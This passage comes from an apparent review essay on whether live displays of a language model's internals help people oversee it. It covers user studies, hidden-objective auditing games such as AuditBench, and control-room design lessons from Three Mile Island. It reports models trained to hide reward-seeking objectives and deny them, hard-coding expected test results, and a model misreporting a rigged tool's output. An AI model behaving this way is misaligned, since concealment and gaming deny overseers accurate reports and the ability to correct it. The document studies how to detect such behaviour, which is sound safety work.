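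The chart made little difference to the outcomes the study did measure. Participants with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts and sent 8.19 messages, compared with 1.58 prompts and 9.13 messages without it. The finished chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups, and after the chat participants in both were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

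Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive companion produce an acceptable one. The toxicity scores fit that explanation, because a warning display can't help much when there is little to warn about. One participant described something like a successful warning. This person had asked for truth and honesty, and the chart indicated that the chatbot was not prioritizing either. "Then the bot presented false information", the participant wrote. A single case can't show how often such warnings would be right, or how many false statements came from chatbots with reassuring charts.

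Trust was the exception. After the chat, the chart group rated their trust in the chatbot at an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group. This gap was a little under half the typical spread of individual ratings (Cohen's d = 0.46). If the chart made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time (p = .042).

People with the chart trusted their chatbots more, although they had not built different ones and felt no better able to predict what the chatbots would do. This seems to be a problem for anyone who wants to use such displays for oversight. Karny and colleagues interpret the result more favorably, suggesting that the chart built trust by letting people see how their instructions affected the model, without giving them an inflated sense of control.

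Either interpretation relies heavily on a weak result. The chart group already reported slightly, though not significantly, more trust before seeing any chart, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ between the groups (p = .437). The researchers made ten such comparisons of the questionnaire answers, and the later difference in trust was the only one with a p-value below .05. One such result in ten could easily be due to chance. The study found higher trust without any sign of better judgement, but it is weak evidence that the chart was the cause.

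### A display that follows the conversation

The 2026 study by Karny and colleagues filled the gap by having people rate the chatbot both before and after talking to it. It also made the display live. The 246 participants, again from Prolific, each completed two sessions. Nobody saw a display in the first session, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. For the second session, they assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

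- **Control** (81 people): a list of six traits with definitions and no scores.
- **Static** (85 people): a sunburst chart based on the system prompt, which stayed the same throughout the chat.
- **Live** (80 people): the same chart, updated after every turn, with a panel below it that plotted any chosen trait over the conversation.

The live version also highlighted changes in trait scores. After each turn, the software found the trait whose score had moved furthest, made the relevant message and the matching parts of the display pulse, and posted a "Behavioral Swing" notice in the chat. Clicking an earlier point in the plot brought back that turn's chart and scrolled to the message. This let a user go from a jump in a score to the text around it, which an overseer needs to do for diagnosis.

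Each participant used two chatbots, one per session, in an order that varied between participants. One was a formal, compliant assistant, and the other was a bold, independent role-player willing to take on any character. In each session, participants read the system prompt one sentence at a time and rated the six traits on scales from −10 to +10, for example from sycophantic to honest. They then chatted freely for ten minutes and rated the same traits again.

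### How the researchers measured error

Dividing the ratings by 10 puts them on the same scale as the trait scores, from −1 to 1. For each participant, Karny and colleagues took the gap between rating and score on each of the six traits, squared the gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root:

error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² )

An error of 0 means perfect agreement. Because the misses are squared, one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.4 on the sixth has an error of 0.6, though their average miss is 0.4. A miss of 1.4 might mean rating the chatbot 0.8 towards "respectful" when its score is 0.6 towards "toxic".

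The scores change during a conversation, so the researchers used three standards: the score from the system prompt before the chat, the score at the last turn, and the average over all turns. They treated the average as the best match for the final rating because participants were judging the whole conversation. In the table, a negative d means a smaller error.

| Participant's rating | Standard | Either display against none | Live against static |
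|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Score at the start | d = −0.49 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Score at the start | d = −0.34 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Score at the last turn | d = −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Average over all turns | d = −0.36 | d = −0.32 |

Participants with either display did better on every measure than those with none, but the effects were modest. If the errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen participant with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen participant without one about 60% of the time.

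People with the live display did better than people with a static chart from before the first message on only one measure, the average over the conversation (p = .037). The study detected no advantage for the live display when the standard was the chatbot's state at the last turn. That is discouraging for oversight, because someone deciding whether to stop a system needs to know its current state.

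The display also helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot. Without a display, people's final ratings had an average error of 0.69 for the role-player and 0.64 for the assistant. Karny and colleagues think this is because the role-player's behaviour is less stable, so people have more to gain from following it. But in simulated conversations, a message designed to shift a trait moved the role-player's scores by 0.25 on average and the assistant's by 0.23. The difference was statistically significant (p = .025), but it seems too small to explain much.

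### Agreeing with the display counted as being right

All of these results share a weakness, because people's ratings were judged against the same scores that the displays showed. A participant who believed the display would be scored as more accurate than one who had never seen it, even if the display was wrong.

The problem is clearest in the ratings made before the chat, where the effect was largest. In the second session, participants with a display had the sunburst next to the rating form, so they could see the answers as they filled it in. After the chat, the form appeared inside the chat area, and Karny and colleagues don't say whether the display was still visible beside it. The instructions asked people to rate the "activation level" of each trait. Participants with a display had been looking at activation levels for ten minutes, while the control group could judge only from the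 chatbot's words.

The user study adds no evidence that the scores describe how the chatbot behaved, because it measured people's errors against those same scores. If the researchers had used made-up numbers as both the display and the standard, people who saw them would probably still have had smaller errors than people who didn't. The real scores are certainly better than made-up numbers, since they rose closely in line with the trait level that test prompts called for.

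Karny and colleagues reply that, at least in the comparison between the live and static displays, people could not simply copy the final rating from the screen because it required an overall judgement of many turns. The live chart showed scores for one turn at a time and the plot followed one trait at a time, so participants had to combine what they had seen with what they remembered of the conversation. This is a fair answer to the charge of copying, but it doesn't make the standard independent, because a person who perfectly averaged a series of wrong readings would still get an error of zero.

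Another result suggests that copying does not fully explain the improvement. The researchers also checked whether participants got the direction of each trait right, such as whether the chatbot ended up on the toxic or the respectful side. Anyone copying the latest chart would have got this right every time, but the displays made no detectable difference (p = .67), even though people who had them came closer to the size of the scores. These participants may have learned from the displays that scores are usually moderate and toned down their ratings. That would reduce their error without improving their understanding of the chatbot, and it would be of little use to an overseer, who needs to know the direction first.

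The baseline results are strange enough to raise doubts about the standard itself. In the first session, after reading the chatbot's instructions and talking to it for ten minutes, participants got the direction of a trait right only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Talking to it seemed to make them less accurate. Measured against the same starting scores, the average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player.

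Karny and colleagues conclude that people are badly miscalibrated and that conversation doesn't help them form an accurate picture of a model. But the same results could arise if the scores don't match what people mean by words like "respectful" and "empathetic", or if a badly placed cutoff between two opposite labels marks sensible answers as wrong. If so, reading more of the chatbot's text could make people's ratings describe its behaviour better while moving them away from the scores.

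One participant, P224, judged a kind-sounding chatbot by what it wrote, and the researchers' measure scored this judgement as badly wrong. The judgement may have been wrong, since Karny and colleagues point out that a model can decide to go along with a user's biases without the decision being visible in its reply. A display that revealed this would be valuable. But the chatbot may instead have been as kind as it sounded, with a score that reflected something else, such as the character it was playing. The error measure can't distinguish between these cases. To do that, someone would have to judge the chatbot's conduct without using the scores, for instance by having people who had never seen the display rate the transcripts.

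This uncertainty also affects the finding about role-play. The display brought people's judgments closest to the scores during role-play, which is also where the scores most need checking. When a chatbot plays a character, its text may well not match its activations, and deception probes are known to raise false alarms when a model is only acting.

### Confidence and trust

One finding, about participants' confidence, depends less on the scores. Before the first session and after the second, participants rated how well they could predict a chatbot's behaviour. The control group's ratings rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = .046), while the groups with a display had no significant increase. Karny and colleagues interpret this to mean that the display limited overconfidence because seeing the scores helped people recognise the limits of their own predictions.

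That would be useful in an overseer, who should check more carefully when unsure. But the evidence for it is thin. A significant rise in one group and no significant rise in the others doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the p-value of .046 is only just below the usual threshold. A display can also hold back confidence by confusing people, and participants rated the live version as less clear than the static one. They did consult the live version more often, though, and the two scored about the same on overall practical usability.

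Trust also rose in the control group, by 0.27 points (p = .014), again without a matching increase in the groups with a display. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the people with the chart ended up trusting their chatbots more. The two studies are therefore inconsistent on whether a display raises trust. In both, trust rose without any measured improvement in judgement, and in the 2026 study this happened among people who had seen no readings and had only spent more time with chatbots.

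### Nobody measured whether people caught misbehaviour

None of the three studies measured whether people caught or stopped misbehaviour that had been established independently of the display. Chen and colleagues had an independent standard in the participants' own accounts of themselves, but used it to check the readings, not the participants. In 2025, Karny and colleagues let participants correct their chatbots by rewriting the prompt, but planted no fault for them to find. Participants in the 2026 study rated the chatbot and had nothing to correct, so anyone who noticed a worrying swing had no reason to do more than remember it for their rating.

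The conditions were also easy. Unlike an agent, a chatbot waits for its user, so participants could study the display for as long as they liked within the ten minutes. Karny and colleagues note that the most worrying drift in companion chatbots develops over days or weeks. They also recommend that future studies register their plans in advance. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which people used live readings to catch misbehaviour and researchers checked what they caught against an independent record.

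## Do tools that look inside models help people find faults in them?

No one has independently tested chatbot dashboards yet, but researchers have tested other tools for looking inside models. They plant a fault in a model or its data, or choose a case the model gets badly wrong, and see whether people who don't know the answer can find the problem. The older experiments, from 2018 to 2023, used models far simpler than a modern chatbot, and most of their results were discouraging.

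### Data scientists and their charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied two tools that data scientists use to check their models. Both chart how much each input, such as a person's age or education, contributes to a prediction. InterpretML does this with a model simple enough to plot directly, while SHAP estimates the contributions for a more complex model after training.

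Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each worked with one of the tools and a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike at age 38 in the model's predictions.

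The researchers asked questions that pointed towards six problems and gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six on average. That average overstates how much the charts helped, because two of the problems could be noticed largely without them. For example, ten of the 11 participants realised that a model built on data from 1994 might not work well today. The other four problems were faults planted in the data, which participants noticed in 11 of 44 possible cases.

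They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and tools. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it significantly less ready for deployment or voice significantly more suspicion. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately explain the score on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the chart of the whole model.

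Kaur and colleagues think that the charts led people to judge quickly although the details needed slow thought, and that people trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available. Participants who didn't understand what a tool did tended to use it to explain away odd results. Those with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The study had no group working without a tool, so it can't show whether people did better or worse with the charts than they would have without them.

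### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions. The simplest version of the formula used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

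A formula that values bathrooms so highly will overprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented such an apartment to see whether people would correct the model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't (p = .003). The result replicated with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

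Unlike the invented apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms had a true price to compare with people's estimates. On that apartment, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people who saw only the predictions, and people who had no model did best. Seeing the two-input formula did make participants better at guessing what the model would predict, but this didn't help them recognise a bad prediction.

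Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced every apartment on their own before they met the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly by showing some of its 800 participants a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who did not see it, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the message was shown.

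The formula was complete and exact, which is worrying for anyone designing a display of a model's internals. No current reading of a language model's activations is nearly as complete or exact, so making readings more accurate may not prevent this kind of distraction. But the formula looked the same for every apartment, so it didn't show when one was unusual. A live reading changes with the case, so a bar that suddenly jumps may work more like the warning message than like the formula, although the message had the advantage of appearing only on the two unusual apartments.

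### Faults that people have not been told to expect

People knew from the warning message where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how much such prior knowledge matters. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data that has nothing to do with the task. If every X-ray of a young child carries the same hospital's tag, a model that estimates age from X-rays may learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones.

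The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious signal. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals.

Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that influenced the prediction. TCAV measures how strongly the prediction depends on a concept the user names. It represents the concept as a direction in the model's activations, much like a trait vector. Influence functions list the training images that most affected the prediction. The table gives the median recommendation for each of the four conditions.

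| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools was effective when people didn't know what to look for. That is slightly harsh, since even without a warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3, while people with no explanation gave it a 4. Such hesitation might lead someone to investigate further. But people with influence functions gave every model the same lukewarm rating, which doesn't help distinguish good models from bad ones.

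Methods that highlight pixels also raised false alarms. In separate tests that compared explanations by computer, they often highlighted the tag on an X-ray even when the model did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to compare explanations and argues that some may reveal unknown spurious correlations.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults called trojans in an image classifier. A trojan makes a model respond to a particular trigger with a particular wrong answer. One trojan could make the classifier label a photo containing a fork as a cicada. Other triggers included a small picture of a clownfish pasted into the image and a texture like elephant skin.

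Casper and colleagues first tested 16 highlighting tools on images that already contained a trigger, which favored the tools. Most still struggled to locate the trigger any better than simple software that traces the edges of objects. The researchers then tested seven methods that need no example of the fault and build images from scratch to provoke the wrong answer. They judged these methods by how well the images helped people identify the trigger. The methods did better than the highlighting tools despite having less information, though the researchers saw much room for improvement.

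A tool that explains the model's response to existing data can't reveal a fault that the data never trigger. This is a serious limit for an auditor, who wants to find the fault before it does harm. It matters less to an overseer watching a live run, because the overseer only needs an explanation of the case on the screen.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The first large test of this kind on a language model was an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense. Reward models are the software that scores a model's replies during training. Four teams who did not know this objective then tried to discover it.

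The researchers planted the objective by training the model on invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as disliking advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The teams could easily see odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the model putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, a team had to find the single motive behind this behaviour.

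Three of the four teams uncovered the model's objective. Two of them could use sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to bias in reward models. The third had no sparse autoencoders but did have the training data and could sample from the model without restrictions. It wrote the opening words of a reply, phrased as the model's private reminder to itself of what not to mention, and let the model continue. The fourth team could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

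This result is only limited evidence that access to internals helps, because one of the winning teams succeeded without it. The losing team lacked several things, including the training data and the ability to write the start of the model's replies, so its loss can't be attributed to any one of them. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result. Researchers who already knew the answer later compared eight techniques and found that analysing the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features were the most effective.

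Even the features may have got much of their value from the training data. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents instead of human teams. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have served as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. Auditors inside a company can often get the training data, but an overseer could not count on it containing a written description of the misconduct.

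### Agents as auditors

AI agents can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer, as people would, so researchers can use them to compare many tools on many models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

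The researchers made four models for each behaviour, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and the other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained both models in each pair not to confess to it, one more strongly than the other.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always talk to the target, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the success rates across the models.

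| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with help from another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from given opening words, with help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

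The three most successful tools get the target to write things it would not normally write in a conversation, and they do not use its activations. For example, when the model that favored Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's lines, it kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the bias. In the assisted versions, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran the target on all of them and gave the results to the auditor.

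Five of the tools used the target's internals: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a verbaliser that answers questions about activations, and the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the network into predictions of the next token. These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by an average of three to four percentage points.

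The strongest result for the internals tools came from a model that had learned from documents to criticise AI regulation. Conversation alone revealed this in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised the number to eight and the verbaliser to 14, but two of the questioning tools reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues found no type of model on which the internals tools as a group beat the best questioning tools.

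Questioning also had limits. The models that come closest to hiding a behaviour competently are those that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

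The faults in the *AuditBench* models were trained in deliberately, which probably makes them easier to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves fairly clear traces in its activations, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The internals tools still came second, so the benchmark is strong evidence against assuming that they help. It is weaker evidence about the best current tools, because natural language autoencoders appeared three months later.

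### Audits with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on the earlier game's misaligned model, which had a hidden tendency to please reward models. They had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model with no prior information about the game. They deliberately trained the verbaliser and a sparse autoencoder on general text that contained none of the game's invented documents.

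Agents with the verbaliser could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it and ran the verbaliser across the reply. The explanations described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the recipes to the other quirks.

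This is the clearest case so far of an auditor learning something from a model's internals that conversation did not reveal. But the test favoured the verbaliser in some respects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. Verbalisers trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but not the reward model behind them. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide the choice of layer.

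The researchers also changed the marking scheme because they thought it had given too little credit to evidence from internals. A report could now succeed by citing evidence that the model internally represented its own behaviour as reward-model bias, which a verbaliser can supply. The change is defensible because the test aimed to uncover information inside the model, but it makes the comparison with other tools less even. The test also covered only one model with one objective.

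When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The verbaliser added nothing in these cases and was almost a distraction. It helped when agents had the data from all stages, because they then tended to look in the wrong place.

The verbaliser did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause. *AuditBench* asked auditors to find a behaviour rather than a motive, which may explain part of the difference in results. Clever questioning is a good way to provoke strange behaviour, but an overseer may find internals more useful for working out why it happens, though one game is weak evidence for this.

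A fault that nobody had planted fits the same pattern. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The fault was obvious from the transcript, but the verbaliser's explanations pointed to a cause. They indicated that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

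### Why a good tool may not help the person using it

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check gave the auditor little help, a result the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". They suggest several reasons for the gap, most of which have a parallel in the experiments with people.

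The simplest reason is that the auditor may not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the opening words of a reply, they often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The versions with help worked better largely because another model had already come up with good prompts.

A tool can also distract its user from the model. Agents that read summaries of earlier automated tests asked the target roughly a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which other agents almost never considered. Similarly, a model steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The people who overlooked three bathrooms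 while studying a formula seem to have been distracted in a similar way.

Finally, a clue helps only if the investigator understands what it points to. One test model wrote the expected test results directly into its code when it couldn't solve a programming problem, as the coding agent in the payment software did. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents investigating the model asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for the cheating. Agents also misread clues in text. Summaries of another model's conversations clearly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook this for sycophancy and missed the hidden behaviour.

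Better auditors may close some of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released far stronger models since Claude Haiku 4.5. Kaur and colleagues found that experience helped people too, but one participant with four years of experience still saw no warning signs in charts that the researchers had deliberately scrambled.

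### From long investigations to live supervision

An overseer may have only seconds while an auditor has hours or days, so the comparison between questioning a model and reading its internals applies less directly to real-time oversight. The best tools in *AuditBench* made the target respond to many invented prompts, which an overseer can't do to an agent halfway through a job without disrupting it. Questioning a copy of the agent would take time. During a run, the realistic alternative to reading activations is reading the agent's text and actions, and none of these studies compared the two.

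Overseers using a real-time display would also have difficulty knowing what to look for, but how much this matters depends on the display. A bar labelled "reward hacking" gives the overseer a guess about what might be wrong, much like the participants who had both TCAV and a warning. An overseer facing a kind of misconduct that no label covers would be more like the participants who had no warning. A list of active features or a paragraph from a verbaliser might cover more possibilities, but the overseer would have to form the right hypothesis from it, which the agents in *AuditBench* often failed to do even with time to investigate.

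Of the older studies, the apartment experiments are probably the closest to live supervision, because people dealt with one case at a time and had to notice for themselves when something was strange. If the result applies to overseers, a panel full of accurate readings could make them more likely to miss an odd command in the agent's text. But the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a trained overseer might learn to check the commands first.

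False leads also do more harm during a live run. In *AuditBench*, nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right, but an overseer who acts on a wrong guess may stop an agent that was working properly.

An overseer needs a warning before the model does harm, whereas timing hardly matters to an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, and in all of them the verbaliser's explanations mentioned the new language well before the model began writing in it. In another test, the model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Even if the verbaliser had worked instantly,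 an overseer would have received that warning no earlier than the misleading report itself.

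## What have control rooms taught about displaying a process no one can see?

Nobody can look into a running nuclear reactor, so its operators depend on instruments, much as the overseer of a language model depends on readings of its activations. Engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying how those instruments mislead people and how to design better ones. Much of that work followed the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

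### A light and a stuck valve

The accident began in the system that carried heat away from the reactor. According to *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), the main feedwater pump failed, heat built up in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and the pressure there rose until a relief valve opened. The reactor then shut down automatically, but its fuel still gave off heat, and the backup water supply was unavailable at first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, notes that both trains of auxiliary feedwater were "valved out of service".

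The relief valve should have closed once the pressure fell. The control system cut the power that held it open, and a light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Reactor coolant escaped through it for more than two hours, until someone shut a second valve in the same pipe. By then the core was severely damaged, and about half of it eventually melted.

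The light showed a commanded state, the position the control system had ordered. A measured state comes from a sensor on the equipment, such as a switch the valve presses as it closes. The two agree while the equipment works, so a light wired to the command appears reliable until the valve sticks. NRC's *Task II.D* records that the regulator afterwards called for changes to give operators "positive indication of valve position".

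An interface for an AI agent would repeat the mistake if it showed "paused" as soon as it sent the pause command, while a program the agent had started was still running. The trait chart that Karny and colleagues tested in 2025 had a milder form of this problem, because its scores came from the chatbot's instructions, not from what the chatbot did.

A second instrument at Three Mile Island also misled the operators, although it measured something real. They had no direct gauge of the water around the fuel, so they judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Normally that level drops when the circuit loses water. But the open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the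 pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

The operators had some evidence that their understanding of the plant was wrong. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, for example, but it had already been running hot before the accident because the valve leaked. More than a hundred alarms also sounded in the first minutes, making any single clue hard to pick out.

The operators' mistake was easy to make. Derivan, who wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a loss of feedwater there also left a relief valve open. The crew took about 20 minutes to find the open valve, and the plant was running at low power, so the fuel survived.

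### Purposes, laws, functions and parts

Adding a sensor to the valve fixes one light, but Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) argue in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that the usual way of designing control rooms was flawed. Designers gave each sensor its own indicator and left operators to work out what the values meant together. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the difficulty by imagining someone tying a shoe with two robot arms while watching 15 gauges, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The gauges might provide all the data needed to tie the shoe, but the person would struggle to see that a lace had snapped.

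Vicente and Rasmussen's remedy starts from the abstraction hierarchy, which Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, had developed earlier. It describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. They apply it to DURESS, a computer simulation of a small water-heating plant. Two pumps feed two tanks through six valves, and each tank has a heater. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying as much water from each as customers demand.

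| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Enough water at the right temperatures |
| Abstract function | The laws that govern it | Conservation of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | The processes it uses | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water |
| Physical function | The parts and their settings | Pumps, valves and heaters |
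| Physical form | Where the parts are and how they look | The layout of tanks and pipes |

Each level describes the purpose of the level below it and the means of achieving the level above. A heater is there to supply heat, which maintains the right amount of energy in the tank and so keeps the water at 40 °C. Faults spread upward through the levels. A leak in the tank disrupts the storage of water, then the balance of mass and energy, and finally the temperature and supply that the plant exists to provide.

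An operator can therefore start at the top, where there is little to check, and work down only through the branch that has gone wrong. A conventional diagram of pipes and valves covers the purposes and the parts but leaves out the levels between them, which the operator has to fill in from memory.

Ecological interface design puts every level of the process on the screen and draws the governing laws as shapes. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) bases the theory on three kinds of mental work: acting on practised skill, following a rule that a familiar cue brings to mind, and reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. A good interface supports all three and never demands harder thinking than the task requires. Reasoning from knowledge matters most when a fault occurs that no procedure covers.

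### Finding a leak with a mass balance

The law of conservation of mass shows how the method works. For a tank in DURESS, Vicente and Rasmussen write it as

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

Here V is the volume of water, W_in and W_out are the flows in and out, and ρ is the density of water, about 1 kg per litre. Suppose a tank holds 400 litres, with 7 kg of water flowing in every second and 5 kg flowing out to customers. The volume should grow by 2 litres a second.

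Now suppose the tank springs a leak of 3 kg a second. The flow meters on the pipes still read 7 and 5, but the volume falls by 1 litre a second. None of the three values is unusual in itself. If a low-level alarm goes off at 100 litres, it will not sound for another five minutes. The relation between the values fails as soon as the leak starts, and the size of the discrepancy gives the size of the leak:

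7 − 5 − (−1) = 3 kg per second

On the ecological display, the operator doesn't have to do this sum. A bar at the top shows the flow in, a bar at the bottom shows the flow out, and a line joins their ends. The line's slope shows how fast the volume should be changing. When more water enters than leaves, the shape looks like a funnel, and the water level shown beside it should be rising. If the level is falling instead, the operator can see that water is leaving by a route the meters don't measure.

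A second shape connects volume, energy and temperature, because the temperature depends on how much water shares the heat. Adding 100 litres at 10 °C to 400 litres at 40 °C cools the tank to 34 °C, even with the heater unchanged. A diagonal line on the display tilts as the volume changes. When the temperature drifts, the operator first checks whether the diagonal has moved. If it has, the cause is in the water flows; otherwise it is in the energy, and the energy display separates the heat that came in with the water from the heat the heater added. The display therefore helps the operator diagnose a problem as well as notice it, whereas separate gauges leave most of the diagnosis to the operator.

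People can also learn how to run the plant from the same picture. Volume affects temperature but not the reverse, so the efficient method is to steady the volume first. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment on a similar system in which most people discovered this only after 12 attempts. They expected the tilting line to make it obvious sooner, but in 1990 they had no results to report.

### Six months with DURESS

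The longest test used a later version of the simulation, DURESS II. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes two groups that ran the simulated plant for six months, one with an ecological display and one with a traditional piping diagram. They started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. At the end, each group switched to the other's display.

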